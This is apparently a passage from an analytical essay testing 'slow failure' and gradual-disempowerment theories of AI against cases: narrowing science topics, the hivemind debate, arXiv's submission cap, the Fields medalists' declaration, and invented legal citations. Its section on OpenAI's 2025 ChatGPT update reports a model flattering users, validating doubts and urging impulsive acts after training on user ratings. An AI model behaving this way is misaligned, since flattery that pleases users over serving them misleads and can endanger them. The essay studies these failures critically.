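Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their interpretation that AI is shrinking the range of topics science studies. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are only 0.75% of the total. Papers that all used telescopes would also cover a narrow range of topics, but that wouldn't show that telescopes had narrowed science. The range has shrunk if scientists gave up questions with little data to write the AI papers, but not if those papers are extra research.

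The gains for individuals are uncertain too. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in the study also predates ChatGPT, and the study's results for language models are preliminary.

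*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found more favorable results. Papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how researchers used it. Papers that adapted AI to the problems of their own field did especially well at introducing new objects of study. The measures of novelty are indirect. The result is also consistent with the narrowing of topics, since fifty papers could each combine ideas in a new way and still all be about the same well-studied protein.

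So far this looks like an ordinary problem in science, where people have always crowded into fashionable topics. Individual scientists' incentives do conflict with the interest of the field, as we would expect from the slow-failure stories, but a difference of 4.63% is small. The evidence for slow failure would be stronger if the range of all papers in a field, including those written without AI, shrank soon after the field adopted AI, and if this happened later in fields that adopted it later.

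### Are AI models' ideas all alike?

Language models could reduce variety more directly if they gave everyone the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they do, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the researchers asked models to write a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers fell into two groups.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined that example in several ways, including labeling what each answer compared time to. None of their methods supported the claim that the answers fell into only two groups.

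Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original paper measured sameness by comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever wrote them. Much of the measured sameness came from answering the same prompt. Some remained, though, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. A fairer test would compare 1,000 AI answers with answers from 1,000 people given the same prompt.

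In follow-up work, rewording the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, although the original paper had concluded that only changes in training would be enough. This helps a novelist who wants 20 different ideas. But a student who wants one good metaphor has no reason to ask for one that differs from her classmates', so the variety may still disappear even when the model could easily provide it.

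These results don't favor slow failure or the competing hypotheses, because they concern what models write. It matters more whether people's own writing and opinions are converging. Researchers could test this by comparing school essays or newspaper editorials from places where AI use is common with those from places where it is rare, and with essays from before 2022.

### A limit on papers

Universities and funders often judge researchers by how many papers they publish. This was never a good measure of scientific progress, but it had some value when every paper took a lot of work. AI has made papers much easier to produce, and the strain is easiest to see at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

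According to arXiv's own figures, given in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then only two to double again. Between 150 and 300 volunteers check them, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), which works out at roughly 135 to 270 papers each in September 2026.

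Not all such figures are reliable. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first found that the number of January papers in one branch of theoretical physics had risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. A reader pointed out that the search was probably counting papers by the date of their last revision. Using the original dates, the count rose from 544 to 617, or 13%. ArXiv's totals count submissions received, so they shouldn't have this problem, but growth is clearly uneven across categories. Submissions in the AI category rose more than sixfold in two years.

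The extra papers affect people who didn't write them. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, complained that a few authors submit large numbers of poor papers and delay the review of good ones by days or weeks. The AI may have helped each of those authors write exactly the paper they asked for, and a satisfied user's conversation can't reveal this kind of spillover.

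ArXiv has tried several fixes. In late 2025, it began requiring outside peer review for review articles and opinion pieces in computer science. The Decoder noted that moderators had previously accepted these at their own discretion. In May, Maruccia (2026) reported a one-year ban for authors who leave obvious unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three awaiting a decision at once. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

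ArXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so submissions per day rose by only 1%. After two years of very fast growth, this could mean that the limit worked a little. One month isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

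A limit on papers per author doesn't cap the total if more people start submitting. Suppose 950 researchers submit one paper each in a month and 50 submit five each, for a total of 1,200. A limit of two papers per person would cut this to 1,050. If the number of researchers then grew by 20%, the total would be 1,260, more than before the limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit itself, arguing that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI can now get from one question to the next in days. Even rejected papers count toward the limit, so an author can lose half a month's allowance to one bad decision. The limit does hold back careful, productive researchers as well as spammers, but without it the careful researchers would still have to wait in a queue behind the spammers.

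ArXiv's trouble is mostly an ordinary institutional problem. A small organization has more work than its volunteers can do, and it noticed this and acted. Its ever broader rules resemble the repairs in Christiano's Part I, which become harder as the world gets more complicated, but an organization learning from experience would also revise its rules. The total number of papers doesn't show which is happening. Better measures would be how long a good paper waits and how many bad ones get through. If both improve and arXiv can lift the limit within a couple of years, this was healthy adaptation. The case for slow failure will be stronger if both keep getting worse after several more rounds of rules.

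### When solving the problem isn't the point

Mathematics has a much better measure of success than counting papers, because a proof is either correct or incorrect, and software can now check many proofs. Solving famous unsolved problems was therefore a good measure of progress, and it usually required new ideas that other mathematicians then spent years studying.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using major open problems. AI had solved one of the field's biggest a week earlier. Tao (2026) posted the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, with a note on how it came about. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems in many areas, but they argue that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. AI companies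 treat famous problems as a benchmark for their products, so they have little reason to care whether anyone learns much from the answers. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is inseparable from usefulness, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know. For example, an engineer might ask whether a bridge design is stable and get a correct proof that it is, when she should have asked whether it stays stable in a changing wind.

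The Fields medalist Terence Tao also worries about how the race to solve open problems with AI affects other researchers. He compares good open problems to a resource that companies are mining faster than it can renew itself (quoted in Willison, 2026). A rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which would end a long tradition of sharing them. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali says that an OpenAI model has solved "entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

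There is also a strong case that AI's results in mathematics are a large gain. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026, mathematicians gave AI models ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data, and the models solved more than half within a week. The models have since solved much harder problems. Once a theorem has a correct proof, anyone can build on it forever. The mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should aim to enlarge public knowledge, whoever finds it, and shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

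Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar case in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He compares the change to the problem of finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great scientists and large rewards. GPS now solves the problem for everyone, and nobody misses the difficulty. Nguyen works for one of the companies the declaration criticizes, but that doesn't affect the argument.

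This makes mathematics a much milder case of proxy failure than Christiano's example of the police. A police department that discourages complaints improves its figures without reducing crime. But a company that proves a theorem without explaining it has still proved the theorem, and people can look for the explanation later. There is a real loss only if nobody looks, or if the rush to solve problems drives away the people who would have.

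M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters most but also blames universities, which rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they published long before AI could write any. He thinks the medalists wasted a chance to demand a better system of rewards. He also questions the assumption that AI will keep getting better at proving theorems without improving at other parts of mathematics. Part I depends on a very similar assumption, that AI will stay better at goals that are easy to measure. If AI could explain its proofs as well as it finds them, much of the medalists' worry would disappear.

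The declaration provides some support for slow failure, because a proxy that had worked for generations stopped working once AI became good enough at it. It is encouraging that the best-informed people in the field noticed quickly and said so in public, but noticing the problem doesn't fix it, and the medalists have no power over the companies. In five years, we should be able to check how many of the AI-proved theorems a human expert can explain to graduate students, how many later papers make real use of them, and whether universities still hire people mainly for the number of results they prove. If most of the theorems remained unexplained and fewer students were training to explain them, this would look like the loss of human skill that gradual disempowerment predicts.

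### A flattering chatbot, withdrawn in three days

OpenAI made the fastest repair in these cases. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

Before OpenAI released the update, it did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reaction. It had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. We should expect this sort of mistake if users tend to approve of conversations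 that put them at risk, as the Claude data suggest.

Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy almost immediately. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports, including from former executives and AI experts, that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) praised the longer follow-up for its detail about how the company builds and tests updates. That detail also lets other companies learn from the mistake.

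The differences from arXiv's experience suggest why some AI problems are easier to repair:

| | ChatGPT update | ArXiv submissions |
|---|---|---|
| How the problem began | All at once | Over about two years |
| Time before a fix | Three days | First new rule in late 2025, general limit in October 2026 |
| Who noticed | Users and outside experts | Staff and volunteer moderators |
| Who controlled the cause | OpenAI | AI companies, universities and thousands of authors |
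| Did the fix work? | Yes, for the worst flattery | Too early to tell |

OpenAI could switch everyone back to an earlier version that worked. ArXiv can't return research to an earlier state in the same way, because it can change its own rules but can't make universities stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish.

The change was also easier to notice because it was sudden, and users could compare Friday's version of ChatGPT with Thursday's. If OpenAI had made the same change in small steps over 18 months, each version would have seemed much like the last, and users might never have complained. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a slight increase in flattery could have affected many conversations.

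Milder flattery survived, and Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to like it. So OpenAI's customers were very good at flagging embarrassing flattery but poor at flagging the pleasant kind.

The withdrawal was healthy adaptation, and it supports the view of Barnett and colleagues that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong. It is weak evidence against slow failure, since Christiano also expected people to fix early problems. How companies handle mild flattery will be more informative, because they could lose customers by fixing it. Independent tests would count against the proxy-failure story if they found that each new generation of models endorsed users' bad decisions less often, even where users preferred the endorsement, and in its favor if the results stopped improving once the flattery was too subtle for users to notice.

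### Invented court cases and invented citizens

Courts had an early warning about AI in 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the decisions.

Courts are better able than arXiv to catch false citations, because each side has a strong reason to check the other's work, and a judge or clerk may still catch what the opposing lawyers miss. But the fine, which newspapers reported around the world, didn't end the practice. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of other cases in which courts dealt with material that AI had invented.

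The list of court cases involving invented citations could grow because more lawyers use AI, because judges check more carefully, or because more people report what they find, so its growth doesn't show that courts are failing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could draw 1,000 briefs at random each year and look up every citation. If the share with invented cases fell while AI use rose, courts would have adapted. It would be more worrying if false citations increasingly ended up in judges' own decisions, where later courts would rely on them. For now, this looks like ordinary carelessness by lawyers in an institution that is unusually good at catching it.

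Government agencies that ask the public to comment on proposed rules have no opponent to check the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. His comments made up more than half of those the government received. People he asked to tell them apart from real comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew the comments.

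Fake comments are older than chatbots, and lobbying groups have long given supporters letters to sign, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI has changed any policy. It does show how an agency could keep receiving thoughtful letters even as fewer of them reflect the views of the people it wants to hear from. Officials could contact a random sample of the people named on the letters and ask whether they had sent the comment and agreed with it, which would teach them more than reading the letters more carefully. If the share who said yes fell year after year while agencies gave the comments the same weight, that would be direct evidence of people losing influence over the state.
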